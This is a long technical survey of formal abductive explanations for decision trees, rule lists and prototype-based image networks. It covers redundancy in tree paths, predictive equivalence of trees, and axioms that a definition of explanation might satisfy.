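For the input (0,1,0,1,0,1,0), the third rule applies and predicts 1. The procedure takes x2 and x4 from that rule and adds x1 to block the first two rules. But x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 are enough to guarantee the prediction. If x4 were 0, the third rule would no longer apply, x1 = 0 would block the fourth, and either the fifth or the sixth would predict 1.

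Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture that for any fixed manual method, there is a rule list for which it leaves redundant conditions in the explanation. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a patient person could run the deletion algorithm on paper and try every input. The conjecture is much more plausible for methods that a person could finish in reasonable time, because finding a single AXp for a rule list is computationally hard in general.

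### Measurements on trees and lists

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compared default readings with irreducible answers to see how redundant the readings are in practice. They reused datasets and models from earlier studies. The trees came from ITI and from IAI with depth limits of six and eight, and the lists came from CN2, a rule-learning algorithm from 1989.

For a tree, the default reading was the input's path. For a list, it was the rule that applied, plus the first failed condition from each earlier rule. As described, this includes earlier rules that predict the same class, which the manual procedure skips. If the software also included them, some of the redundancy in the lists comes from an overly cautious reading.

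A program then deleted literals from each reading until what remained was an AXp. Redundancy was the share of literals deleted. Each AXp could not be reduced further but was not necessarily the smallest, so a more thorough search could have raised the redundancy figures but not lowered them.

For each dataset, they computed the lowest, average and highest redundancy over its instances. In the most redundant datasets, the average reached about 60% for IAI trees and about 50% for CN2 lists, and ITI trees had the highest averages. In many datasets, at least some instances had a default reading with nothing to remove, while in others some readings were 80% to 100% redundant. A reading is 100% redundant only if the model makes the same prediction for every input, which leaves little to explain.

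The results show that heavy redundancy occurs in ordinary trained models, not just in functions chosen to illustrate it. They are weaker evidence of how much redundancy a user should expect. The average for a typical dataset would be better evidence of that, preferably reported with the number of literals deleted as well as the percentage.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also discuss a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths contain 19 tests. On one path that predicts the disease, at least 10 of the 19 literals are redundant. A doctor would surely prefer a list of nine findings to one of 19. They couldn't get the tree in a machine-readable form, so they found the redundant literals by inspecting it themselves. This is slight evidence against their view that people can't simplify such readings by hand. However, they are experts who knew exactly what to look for,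 and they don't claim that the remaining nine literals are all necessary.

### How much there is to remove

Marques-Silva accepts that a redundant path is still a correct explanation, but argues that if redundancy were acceptable, one could also defend listing every feature of the input as the explanation.

This is a good argument against treating correctness as the only standard. In any model, the complete input determines the prediction, but nobody would be satisfied with it as a reason. But a defender of paths can say that an explanation must be correct and reasonably short, but need not be irreducible. If a dataset has 58 features and a tree has six levels, a path leaves out at least 52 features. Someone can accept one unnecessary literal in a path of six without having to accept those 52 features as well.

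Another reply is that small trees leave little to remove, and the results for IAI mostly support it. Izza and colleagues give detailed results for 30 datasets, and 27 of the IAI trees have at least one path with a redundant test. In 19 of those 27, the average share of redundant tests on such paths is 25% or less. A path in these trees has at most six tests, so a quarter of it is one test or perhaps two. Few readers would find five tests much easier to follow than six. They could still be misled about which of the six mattered, but a note at each leaf would prevent that.

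Marques-Silva responds that people also use large, deep trees. That is true, and the case for a computed answer is strong for the 19 tests in the coronary tree. But this is a reason not to call that tree interpretable just because it is a tree. Rudin would probably agree, since she asks for small trees.

Neither reply works as well for rule lists. The obvious reading of a list can be incorrect, so its defenders can't say it is merely too long. Readers who follow the manual procedure get a correct answer, but the length of that answer depends on how far down the list the prediction came from. In a list of 30 rules, explaining the default prediction may take one condition for every earlier rule that predicts a different class, even though the default has no conditions of its own.

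## When different trees compute the same function

Two decision trees can agree on every input and still give a reader different reasons for the same prediction. Take the function "x1 and x2", which is 1 only if both features are 1. A tree can compute it by testing either feature first:

```
Tree A                              Tree B
x1 = 0: predict 0                   x2 = 0: predict 0
x1 = 1: predict the value of x2     x2 = 1: predict the value of x1
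```

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income (x1 = 1) and a long credit history (x2 = 1). Trees A and B make the same decision for every applicant, and both refuse an applicant with neither, the input (0,0), after a single test. Someone reading tree A will tell her that her income was too low, while someone reading tree B will tell her that her credit history was too short.

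Both readings are true, and neither contains an unnecessary condition. Low income or a short history alone is enough for a refusal, so {1} and {2} are both AXps, whichever tree the lender uses. Each reading therefore correctly answers the WHY question, but the order of the tests determines which one the applicant hears. If she hears only about her income, she may expect a raise to get her the loan, but the only CXp is {1,2}, so she would need a longer history too.

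Trees that give the same prediction on every point of feature space are predictively equivalent. When two experts pick different near-optimal trees and find different reasons in them, the reasons may reflect a real difference between the models, because the trees may give different predictions for some inputs. Trees A and B are predictively equivalent, so different reasons found in them cannot reflect a difference in what they predict.

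### Converting a tree to a formula

In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish and colleagues argue that a tree can mislead because it represents both a classifier and one way of evaluating it. Rudin is a coauthor, so the argument comes from the researchers who recommend using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. McTavish and colleagues also accept the finding by Izza and colleagues that paths often contain unnecessary conditions.

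Their remedy is to convert the tree to a formula that doesn't depend on the order of the tests:

1. Write each path to class 1 as an "and" of its literals, and join these with "or".
2. Find all the prime implicants of the result.
3. Keep the smallest selection of prime implicants that still covers every input in class 1.
4. Do the same for class 0.

Steps 2 and 3 are the Quine-McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. The tic-tac-toe tree's five paths to class 1 contain 17 literals in total. The method replaces them with the tree's five prime implicants for a win, which contain nine. The three paths to class 0 become two terms. In each, x lacks the centre and both corners from one bracket of the tree's formula, either x2 and x3 or x4 and x5. For both tree A and tree B, the method gives "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" for class 1 and "x1 = 0 or x2 = 0" for class 0.

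McTavish and colleagues prove four properties of this minimal form:

- Faithfulness: on any complete input, the form gives the same prediction as the tree.
- Completeness: if some values are missing, the form gives a prediction exactly when every way of filling them in would lead the tree to that prediction.
- Succinctness: if one explains a prediction by citing a term that the input satisfies, no condition in that term is redundant.
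- Resolution of equivalence: two trees get the same form if and only if they are predictively equivalent.

A minimal form can leave out some of the reasons for a prediction. For example, the function "if x1 = 1, predict x2, otherwise predict x3" has the minimal form

(x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3)

Step 3 drops the remaining prime implicant, "x2 and x3", because every input it covers already satisfies one of these two terms. McTavish and colleagues also offer a longer version, called the Blake canonical form, that keeps all the prime implicants for people who want every reason.

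### How many near-optimal trees are duplicates

For each of 12 datasets, McTavish and colleagues used existing software to list every near-optimal tree with at most three tests on a path. They then counted the different functions these trees compute. For the COMPAS data on re-arrest, the software found 12,785 trees on average. Removing trees with trivial redundancies, meaning a final test whose two leaves predict the same class, left 3,913. Keeping one tree for each minimal form left 2,135. On 11 of the 12 datasets, fewer than half of the trees remained at the end. The exception was the task of recognizing one species of iris, for which a single test is enough.

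These counts still include some duplicates. The 2025 method treats "age at most 20" and "age at most 30" as unrelated features, so it distinguishes between trees that differ only for people who are at most 20 but not at most 30. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, link such thresholds, which gives the last column of this table:

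| Dataset | All near-optimal trees | Without trivial redundancies | One per minimal form | One per function, thresholds linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 |
| FICO (credit default) | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 |

For COMPAS, that is about 20 trees for every function. A court that picked one of them would also be picking a set of readings, though the predictions give no reason to prefer it over the others. The counts don't show how often equivalent trees give different readings for an actual defendant, which would measure the problem more directly.

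The order of the tests also affects some measures of feature importance. Gini importance measures how well a feature's tests separate the classes. If all four inputs to "x1 and x2" are equally common, tree A makes x2 twice as important as x1, and tree B makes x1 twice as important as x2. The function is symmetric in the two features, so the difference comes entirely from the order. Duplicates can also distort averages over all near-optimal trees, because a function is counted once for every tree that computes it. In a simulation where McTavish and colleagues knew the true importance of three features, removing the duplicates brought all three estimates closer to the true values.

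### Predictions with missing values

If the lender doesn't know the applicant's income but knows that her credit history is short, it can't follow tree A past the first test. Tree B leads immediately to a refusal. Since the trees are equivalent, tree A would also lead to a refusal whatever her income, and the minimal form shows this.

McTavish and colleagues measured how often this helps by training ordinary CART trees with at most three tests on a path and then deleting values at random from the test data. With half of the values missing, the minimal form determined the prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as tracing the path did, depending on the dataset. In these cases, every possible way of filling in the missing values leads to the same class.

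The experiment somewhat favors the method because each yes-or-no feature was deleted separately, so the data might lack the answer to "age at most 20" but still contain the answer to "age at most 30". When McTavish and colleagues deleted whole original features instead, the minimal form settled fewer cases, though still many more than tracing did.

This result also applies to explanations, because the known values determine a prediction exactly when they form a sufficient set. A method that can handle missing values must therefore be able to test for sufficiency.

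### The reply from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, agree that duplicates are common and worth removing, but object to the conversion. They prove that it can take exponential time and memory, using trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes, where r can be any whole number. Such a tree consists of r blocks, each of which tests two features:

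```
Block k: test x(2k−1) and x(2k)
    both are 0:          predict 0
    exactly one is 1:    predict 1
    both are 1:          go to block k+1
After block r: predict the value of x(2r+1)
```

If every feature is 1, the tree predicts 1. Changing the prediction to 0 requires setting both features in some block to 0, or setting the last feature to 0. An AXp must therefore contain one feature from each block and the last feature. Each of the r blocks has two choices, so this one input has 2^r AXps. With r = 3, the tree has 21 nodes and the input has eight AXps. With r = 20, the tree has only 123 nodes but the input has more than a million AXps. Since the conversion starts by finding all the prime implicants, it has to find every one of these.

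Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also point out that a function can have more than one minimal form. In their example, four features serve as the binary digits of a number from 0 to 15, and the function is 1 for 0, 1, 5, 7, 8, 10, 14 and 15. Each prime implicant covers two of these numbers, and four prime implicants can cover all eight in two ways:

```
Form 1:  {0,1}  {5,7}   {14,15}  {8,10}
Form 2:  {0,8}  {1,5}   {7,15}   {10,14}
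```

So the formulas can still have the same problem as trees A and B. For the input 0, where all four digits are 0, a reader of form 1 would cite the first three digits, and a reader of form 2 would cite the last three.

If a program gave form 1 for one tree and form 2 for an equivalent tree, it would wrongly report that they compute different functions. McTavish and colleagues prevent this by sorting the prime implicants and always choosing between them in the same way, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that the comparison is then correct. They object that the software relies on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and nobody has formally proved that SymPy always makes the same choice. McTavish and colleagues told them that they had inspected and tested the code for this. This objection is much weaker than the one about time, because the reply gives no example of a wrong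 result, and an error could only leave a duplicate in the collection, never remove a tree that computes a different function.

### Working on the tree itself

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev then show that none of these tasks needs the conversion. A program can test whether known values are sufficient by checking whether they rule out every path to another class, and the deletion algorithm uses this test to find an AXp.

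The program compares two trees in a similar way. It pairs each path in one tree with every path in the other that predicts a different class. If two such paths have no conflicting literals, some input follows both, and the trees disagree about it. If every pair conflicts, the trees are equivalent. Trees A and B have four such pairs, because each tree has one path to class 1 and two paths to class 0. The path to class 1 requires both features to be 1, while every path to class 0 requires one of them to be 0, so all four pairs conflict.

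The new algorithms are much faster than SymPy on the block trees. SymPy took 40 seconds to convert a tree with 33 nodes and 46 minutes for one with 39 nodes. With 45 nodes, it had not finished after more than 41 hours. With 1,203 nodes, the new algorithms found an AXp in 1.7 seconds and compared two trees in 3.7 seconds. With 6,003 nodes, these tasks took about four and eight minutes.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev chose these trees to be as hard as possible for the conversion. A tree with at most three yes-or-no tests on a path has no more than 15 nodes, and the conversion worked on such trees in the original experiments. But it can also be too slow for ordinary trees. When McTavish and colleagues tried deeper trees, it failed to finish within 12 hours on the COMPAS and wine data. They later added a faster method for missing values, which follows both branches whenever a value is missing and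 checks whether all the leaves it reaches give the same prediction.

The 2026 paper drops the conversion. To remove duplicates from a collection of trees, McTavish and colleagues build a list of inputs on which the trees kept so far give different patterns of predictions. A new tree whose pattern matches none of theirs must compute a new function. If its pattern matches that of an earlier tree, the program compares those two trees in full. It then either discards the new tree as a duplicate or finds an input on which the two disagree and adds that input to the list. Each tree needs at most one full comparison, whereas the simplest use of the method from the reply would compare every tree with every other. In their tests, this was several orders of magnitude faster than either earlier approach. They also note that Cockett in 1987 and Zantema and colleagues in 1998 had versions of a fast way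 to compare two trees.

### Where the two groups now agree

Both groups accept that a path can contain unnecessary conditions and that predictions give no reason to prefer one equivalent tree over another. Both now also compare trees directly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that equivalent trees have the same sufficient sets and AXps, and that two classifiers with the same AXps for every class must be equivalent. McTavish and colleagues don't call their explanations AXps, but the terms of their minimal form meet the same definition.

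This differs considerably from the claim that an interpretable model provides its own explanations. If a tree's path can change while its predictions stay the same, the path alone can't be the reason for a prediction, at least for someone who wants to know which features mattered. But McTavish and colleagues still want people to read the whole model as a formula. That works well for the tic-tac-toe tree, where the formula for a win has five short terms. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede that choosing a smallest set of terms can help interpretability, even though it isn't needed to compare trees. For a large tree, the formula may be far too long to read or even compute, but a program can still find one reason for one prediction.

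A formal definition doesn't settle which reason the refused applicant should hear. The deletion algorithm returns either her income or her credit history, depending on which it frees first. A lender can at least fix the order openly, and the algorithm will then return the same answer for both trees. Answers restricted to the features on a path would still differ, with income for tree A and credit history for tree B.

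### When the order of the tests matters

Suppose x1 is a blood test that costs $10 and x2 is a scan that costs $500, and a clinic recommends surgery only if both are positive. If each is negative for half of the patients, independently of the other, tree A costs $260 per patient on average. Tree B costs $505 because every patient gets the scan. A clinic would therefore prefer tree A, even though the two trees are equivalent.

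McTavish and colleagues measured how much a better order of tests could save. They gave each feature a random cost from 1 to 10 and trained a program to choose which feature to buy next, stopping as soon as the known values were sufficient. The program was cheaper on average than following the tree on every dataset except one, whose tree has only one test. It sometimes saved money even on trees that another algorithm had optimized for cost, because that algorithm also had to keep the tree small. McTavish and colleagues suggest using a small tree to communicate the model and a different order of tests to evaluate it.

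If a patient asks why she didn't get a scan, the answer has to mention the order of the tests, because the blood test came first and its negative result made the scan unnecessary. The negative blood test alone is enough to explain why the clinic didn't recommend surgery. But the order still limits which explanations the clinic can give. A negative scan would also have ruled out surgery, but the clinic can't cite a scan it never did. The standard definition of an AXp assumes that every value is known, so here it has to start from the values the clinic measured.

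## Image models built to be interpretable

A path through a decision tree always guarantees the prediction, though it may contain unnecessary conditions. The explanation usually read from an image model built to be interpretable can leave out conditions needed for that guarantee.

A single pixel means little to a person, so an interpretable image model has to work with larger units. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. Its main test was to tell apart 200 species of bird.

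### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

The network works in three steps:

1. An encoder, taken from an ordinary image-recognition network, turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that stands for one region. The whole grid is the picture's latent representation.
2. A prototype layer compares all 49 vectors with 2,000 stored vectors called prototypes, ten for each species. If d is the distance between two vectors and ε is a tiny constant, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), so closer vectors score higher. For each prototype, the layer keeps only the best score among the 49 regions.
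3. For each species, a final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training picture of the same species, so it can display the prototype as a piece of a real photograph. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. A final stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on identifying a species by ruling out others.

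In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for a prototype of a woodpecker's head and 4.392 for a prototype of a wing. The program draws a box around the matching part of the photograph and shows the prototype beside it. Rudin and colleagues put such an explanation into words for a sparrow, which the network recognizes "because its head looks like that prototypical head from a clay-colored sparrow".

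Chen and colleagues call this reasoning transparent because the comparisons produce the prediction, whereas other methods look for an explanation afterwards. On the birds, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes, and sometimes higher.

### Why the best matches may not be enough

All 2,000 scores together determine the prediction, but people don't want to read that many. The usual explanation shows a fixed number of the best matches, in practice as many as each class has prototypes, which is ten here. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, point out that two pictures can share these best matches and still get different predictions.

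They illustrate this with a network that tells royal penguins from emperor penguins. Here is a smaller version with three prototypes:

| Prototype | Score for this picture | Weight for "royal" | Weight for "emperor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: royal beak | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| B: emperor neck patch | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| C: emperor beak | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The total for "royal" is 10 × 8 = 80 and the total for "emperor" is 10 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 40, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the network shows only its best match, the explanation is that the picture contains a royal beak. But another picture could score 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. Its best match would be the same royal beak with the same score, but the total for "emperor" would be 10 × 7 + 10 × 6 = 130, so the network would predict an emperor penguin.

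Readers can't tell from the usual reading whether the evidence it leaves out would have changed the prediction. A defender could reasonably reply that it is meant only to list the main evidence, not to give a guarantee.

### A condition that guarantees the class

An AXp guarantees a prediction by fixing some of the input's features, and in a picture those are pixels. Soria and colleagues instead state the condition in terms of the latent representation. Write f for the encoder, v for the picture and c for its predicted class. An abductive latent explanation, or ALE, gives a condition φ that f(v) meets and for which

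```
∀x ∈ F:  f(x) meets φ  →  κ(x) = c
```

In words, every picture whose latent representation meets the condition gets the class c.

The simplest kind of ALE lists the highest prototype scores in order. Since these are the highest scores, every omitted prototype must score between 0 and the lowest score listed. The program then finds the combination of scores within these ranges that most favours a rival class. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the list is an ALE. Otherwise the program adds the next-highest score and repeats the check.

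For the penguin, the list "A = 8" allows B and C to be as high as 8, so the score for "emperor" could reach 160 and beat the predicted class's 80. If the list also includes "B = 3", C can be at most 3, so "emperor" can reach only 60 and the prediction is guaranteed. B is the score for an emperor marking, which counts against the prediction. A reader needs to know that this marking is faint, though the phrase "this looks like that" suggests that an explanation contains only resemblances that support the prediction.

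The program can find the worst case without a search because the final layer only adds weighted scores. When comparing class c with a rival class k, it gives each prototype its lowest possible score if the prototype's weight is greater for c than for k, and its highest possible score otherwise.

Soria and colleagues also use geometry to narrow the ranges. The distances between prototypes are part of the trained model, so the distance from a region's vector to one prototype limits its distance to the others. Suppose the penguin picture has only one region and, for simplicity, that a score is 10 minus the distance. A score of 8 for A then means a distance of 2. If B is at a distance of 8 from A, the region must be at least 6 from B, so B can score at most 4. If C is at a distance of 10 from A, C can score at most 2. "Emperor" can then score at most 60, and this time the score for A is enough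 by itself.

One geometric method uses the triangle inequality. A second uses the distances to several prototypes at once. Each distance places the vector on the surface of a sphere around a prototype, and the program finds a smaller sphere that encloses the points where these spheres meet. With either method, an explanation is a set of pairs, each giving the similarity of one region to one prototype. The program adds pairs until the prediction is guaranteed, then tries to remove them one by one, much as the deletion algorithm does with features.

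### How many prototypes the guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average size of an explanation, with separate figures for right and wrong predictions:

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | Best matches needed (right / wrong) | Pairs needed with the triangle inequality (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
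| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 9 / – | 6 / – |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 37 / 62 | 7 / 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 868 / 941 | 277 / 394 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 194 / 526 | 395 / 974 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 68 / 123 | 749 / 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12 / 141 | 992 / 31,634 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 217 / 352 | 671 / 98,000 |

(The sample of digits contained no wrong predictions.)

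On every dataset except the digits, the average explanation needs more than the ten best matches. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading. This is plausible for birds, where explaining a correct prediction takes 217 matches on average. For cars the average is only 12, so ten matches may well be enough for many pictures, though the average doesn't show how many.

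Wrong predictions need much longer explanations. For the misclassified images of birds and pets, the geometric explanation had to include every possible pair. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of an explanation as a warning that the model is uncertain. This could be useful even if nobody reads the explanation.

The paper presents the large sizes as a finding about the networks, one that "nuances their previous claim of interpretability". But the sizes also depend on the method. The program allows all the unlisted scores to take their worst values together, and perhaps no real picture would produce that combination. A set of pairs that the program can't shorten may therefore still contain pairs that the prediction doesn't need, so the reported sizes are upper limits on what a guarantee requires.

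The geometric search was also slow. The method with spheres exceeded a two-day limit on some of the datasets with larger pictures.

### Other ways to measure similarity

Later prototype networks don't all use ordinary distance. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the method to several of them. The list of best matches needs no change beyond the lowest possible score, because it doesn't depend on how the network calculates similarity. The geometric methods do need new bounds:

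- TesNet compares the directions of vectors. Angles between directions also obey a triangle inequality, so the same reasoning works on the surface of a sphere.
- Gaussian networks give each prototype its own spread. The program rescales the scores to ordinary distances, applies the old bounds and converts the results back.
- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average score over the whole picture from its best score, so the program has to bound both.
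- PIP-Net makes each region's scores add up to 1. If a region scores 0.9 for one prototype, all the others together can have only 0.1 of that region.

PIP-Net has no negative weights, and most of its weights are zero. The program can therefore start with the few prototypes that count towards the predicted class, which give that class's exact total. It then assumes that every other prototype has the maximum score of 1, and replaces these assumed scores with actual ones until no other class could have a higher total. This took an average of 103 prototypes for flower images and 30 for pet images, and less than a tenth of a second.

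The next table gives the average number of best matches needed on three datasets:

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian | 257 | 63 | 95 |

PIP-Net's average of 18 matches for birds has a standard deviation of 38, so the explanations for many birds probably use only a few matches while some use a great many. Its explanations were shorter than ProtoPNet's, and it was only about one percentage point less accurate on birds (82.7% against 83.9%).

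Lists of best matches usually took between 0.03 and 2 seconds to compute. The geometric methods took far longer. For a bird in ProtoPNet, the triangle inequality took three and a half minutes on average and the spheres took 41 minutes. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, both geometric methods ran out of time on the birds.

The flower results also show that the length of an explanation depends heavily on the bounds. For the same ProtoPNet, explanations averaged 5,273 pairs with the triangle inequality and 675 with the spheres. Most pairs in the longer explanations were therefore needed only because the triangle inequality gave looser bounds.

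Soria and colleagues prefer to compare networks by relative size, the share of all possible statements that an explanation uses. By this measure, PIP-Net's geometric explanations are the smallest, at 0.1–0.2%. Relative size is a fair way to compare networks with different grids, but for flowers 0.2% still means 250 pairs that a person would have to read.

### From the score back to the picture

The encoder gives each picture exactly one latent representation, so an ALE is a true statement about pictures. But a person can't check its condition by eye, as they could check whether x holds a corner in tic-tac-toe, because the network has to compute whether a region scores 8 for prototype A. Soria and colleagues note that they added labels such as "royal beak" to make their example easy to follow, and that training neither uses nor produces them.

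Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They added noise too faint to see to photographs of birds. The network then gave a bird's stomach a high similarity score to a prototype of a bird's head, and still named the right species. An ALE for such a picture could list that score and correctly guarantee the species, but a viewer who took the score to mean "this has the right head" would be wrong.

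Their other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, applied JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. On test pictures of those species, the scores of the best-matching prototypes were sharply lower for uncompressed versions than for compressed ones, although the two look nearly the same. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but the displayed patches didn't show this.

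The box drawn on the picture can also be in the wrong place. A region's vector may depend on the entire picture, but the program places the box as if the vector depended only on that region. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that changing only pixels outside the box could lower a prototype's score, in one example by 75%. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable of four networks on most of their measures, and TesNet the least. Training the network to give similar scores when the rest of the picture is hidden reduced the problem, but took about 40% longer.

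In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found that inaccurate boxes can also make a model look worse than it is. They studied ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. With the standard boxes, 35% of its prototypes seemed to show background rather than the bird, but this fell to 0.5% with a method that traces a score back to the pixels that affect it most. Better boxes can therefore fix much of the location problem.

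A match in a prototype network doesn't specify whether the network responded to colour, shape or texture, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) conclude from a survey of 53 papers in *This looks like what?*. Two viewers could see the same pair of patches and give different reasons for the match. Networks with short explanations have this problem too. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) rates PIP-Net the most interpretable of the networks it compares, but finds that people can often guess a prototype's concept from one picture and then see mismatches in the nearest other examples.

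Soria and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that ALEs are easier to interpret than sets of pixels because ALEs refer to concepts people can handle, but they acknowledge as a limitation that prototypes are "not directly linked to human concepts". They consider explanations with thousands of pairs too big to be useful. Two of them, Romain Xu-Darme and Zakaria Chihani, had already concluded in the 2023 paper on boxes that closeness between latent vectors isn't enough to make a model interpretable.

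An abductive explanation (AXp) over pixels would avoid the gap between picture and vector, since it fixes part of the picture itself. But computing one for a large network takes a great deal of computation, and a scattered set of pixels may be no easier for a person to understand than a vector. With birds, a viewer can at least notice when the network matches a head to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical scans, where a doctor may be relying on the network to find signs of disease that nobody yet knows how to recognize.

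## What properties a definition of explanation should satisfy

Paths, AXps and lists of matching prototypes are all answers to the question "why this prediction?", and they often disagree. Comparing them on examples shows where they differ, but not which differences make an answer worse. Economists who study voting face a similar problem, because there are many ways to count votes. They often begin by writing down how a good voting rule should behave, then find out which rules behave that way.

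These properties are called axioms. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) describe an axiom as a property that someone has argued for and stated precisely, such as that a voting rule should treat all voters equally. An impossibility result proves that no rule can have a certain combination of properties, and a characterization result proves that only one rule, or one family of rules, has them all. Axioms in mathematical logic are supposed to be "obviously true", but an axiom about voting is at best "obviously desirable", so people can reasonably reject it.

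An explainer is the counterpart, for explanations, of a voting rule. It is a function that takes a model and an instance and returns a set of explanations. For the tic-tac-toe board where x holds all four corners, one explainer returns the path through the tree and another returns all four AXps.

### Seven properties

Here are seven properties that one might want an explainer to have. Three of the examples reuse this rule list:

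```
IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1   THEN 1
ELSE IF x3 = 1         THEN 0
ELSE                        1
```

- Success: the explainer returns at least one explanation for every input. An explainer that returned only single features that fix the prediction by themselves would fail on the board (0,0,1,0,1), where no single square is enough.
- Non-triviality: it never returns an empty explanation. For the input (0,0,0), the list reaches its default, which has no conditions. Someone who cites the conditions of the rule that applied therefore cites nothing.
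- Feasibility: an explanation contains only values that the input has. "x holds the centre" guarantees a predicted win, but it can't explain the predicted win on a board where x lacks the centre.
- Sufficiency: every input with the values in the explanation gets the same class. The condition of the second rule, x3 = 1, fails this test, since (1,1,1) gets a 1.
- Irreducibility: dropping any value from the explanation would make it insufficient. The path for the board (0,0,1,0,1) fails this test, since two of its five literals are enough.
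- Coherence: an explanation of one class and an explanation of another never fit the same input. The list breaks this if one cites the rule that applied. It predicts 1 for (1,1,0) because x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and 0 for (0,1,1) because x3 = 1, but (1,1,1) has all of those values.
- Invariance: two models that agree on every input get the same explanations. Paths fail here, because reordering the tests in a tree can change a path without changing any prediction.

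In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) define four axioms for explanations of single inputs (success, non-triviality, irreducibility and coherence) and three more for features that constrain one another. They illustrate a violation of coherence with a classifier that calls a mouse a mammal "because mice give milk" and an eagle a non-mammal "because eagles lay eggs". A platypus gives milk and lays eggs, so the two explanations together would make it both a mammal and a non-mammal.

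### Why sufficient sets are coherent

Any explainer that returns only sufficient sets is coherent. Suppose that S is sufficient for the class c of an input v, and that S′ is sufficient for a different class c′ of an input v′. Now suppose that some input x agrees with v on S and with v′ on S′. Then:

```
κ(x) = c     because S is sufficient for c
κ(x) = c′    because S′ is sufficient for c′
```

A classifier gives each input exactly one class, so no such x exists.

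The two explanations must therefore contradict each other about at least one feature. Otherwise, combining their values and choosing any values for the other features would produce an input that fits both. For example, the tic-tac-toe tree predicts 1 for (0,0,1,0,1) because x3 = 1 and x5 = 1, and 0 for (0,0,1,0,0) because x1 = 0, x4 = 0 and x5 = 0. These explanations contradict each other about x5, the top-right corner.

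The proof depends on each input having only one class, so it doesn't cover a decision set with negative overlap.

### Three explainers compared

The next table compares three explainers for classifiers that give at least two different classes. A "no" means that the explainer lacks the property for at least one model.

| Property | Path in a tree | Rule that applied in a list | AXps |
|---|---|---|---|
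| Success | yes | yes, if the default counts as a rule | yes |
| Non-triviality | yes | no | yes |
| Feasibility | yes | yes | yes |
| Sufficiency | yes | no | yes |
| Irreducibility | no | no | yes |
| Coherence | yes | no | yes |
| Invariance | no | no | yes |

The three-rule list already demonstrates three of the failures in the middle column. Irreducibility fails for a list that predicts 1 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, otherwise predicts 1 if x1 = 1, and otherwise predicts 0. The first rule applies to (1,1), but x1 = 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction. Invariance fails for the same reason as in trees A and B, since swapping two rules that refuse a loan can change which one applies without changing any decision.

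AXps satisfy success because the set of all features is always sufficient, and the deletion algorithm can shrink it to an AXp. They satisfy non-triviality because the empty set is sufficient only if every input gets the same class. Feasibility, sufficiency and irreducibility are part of their definition, and coherence follows from the proof above. They satisfy invariance because the definition refers only to the function a model computes.

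Having more of the properties in the table doesn't necessarily make an explainer more useful. An explainer that always returns the entire input has every property except irreducibility, which is one more than the tree path has. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, call this the trivial explainer and describe it as "definitely not useful for users", although it also satisfies most of their axioms. A tree path, by contrast, leaves out every feature that the tree didn't test for that input, which can be most of them.

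Using AXps doesn't give a unique solution either. If x holds all five squares in the tic-tac-toe example, one explainer could return all five AXps, another only the smallest (the centre), and a third the one the deletion algorithm finds using a fixed order. All three have all seven properties.

Feasibility, sufficiency and irreducibility together allow an explainer to return only abductive explanations (AXps), and success requires it to return at least one. Invariance requires that its choice of AXps depend only on the input and the function, not on how the model is written. An explainer that keeps only the AXps whose features lie on the input's path has six of the properties but lacks invariance, because the path depends on how the model is written.

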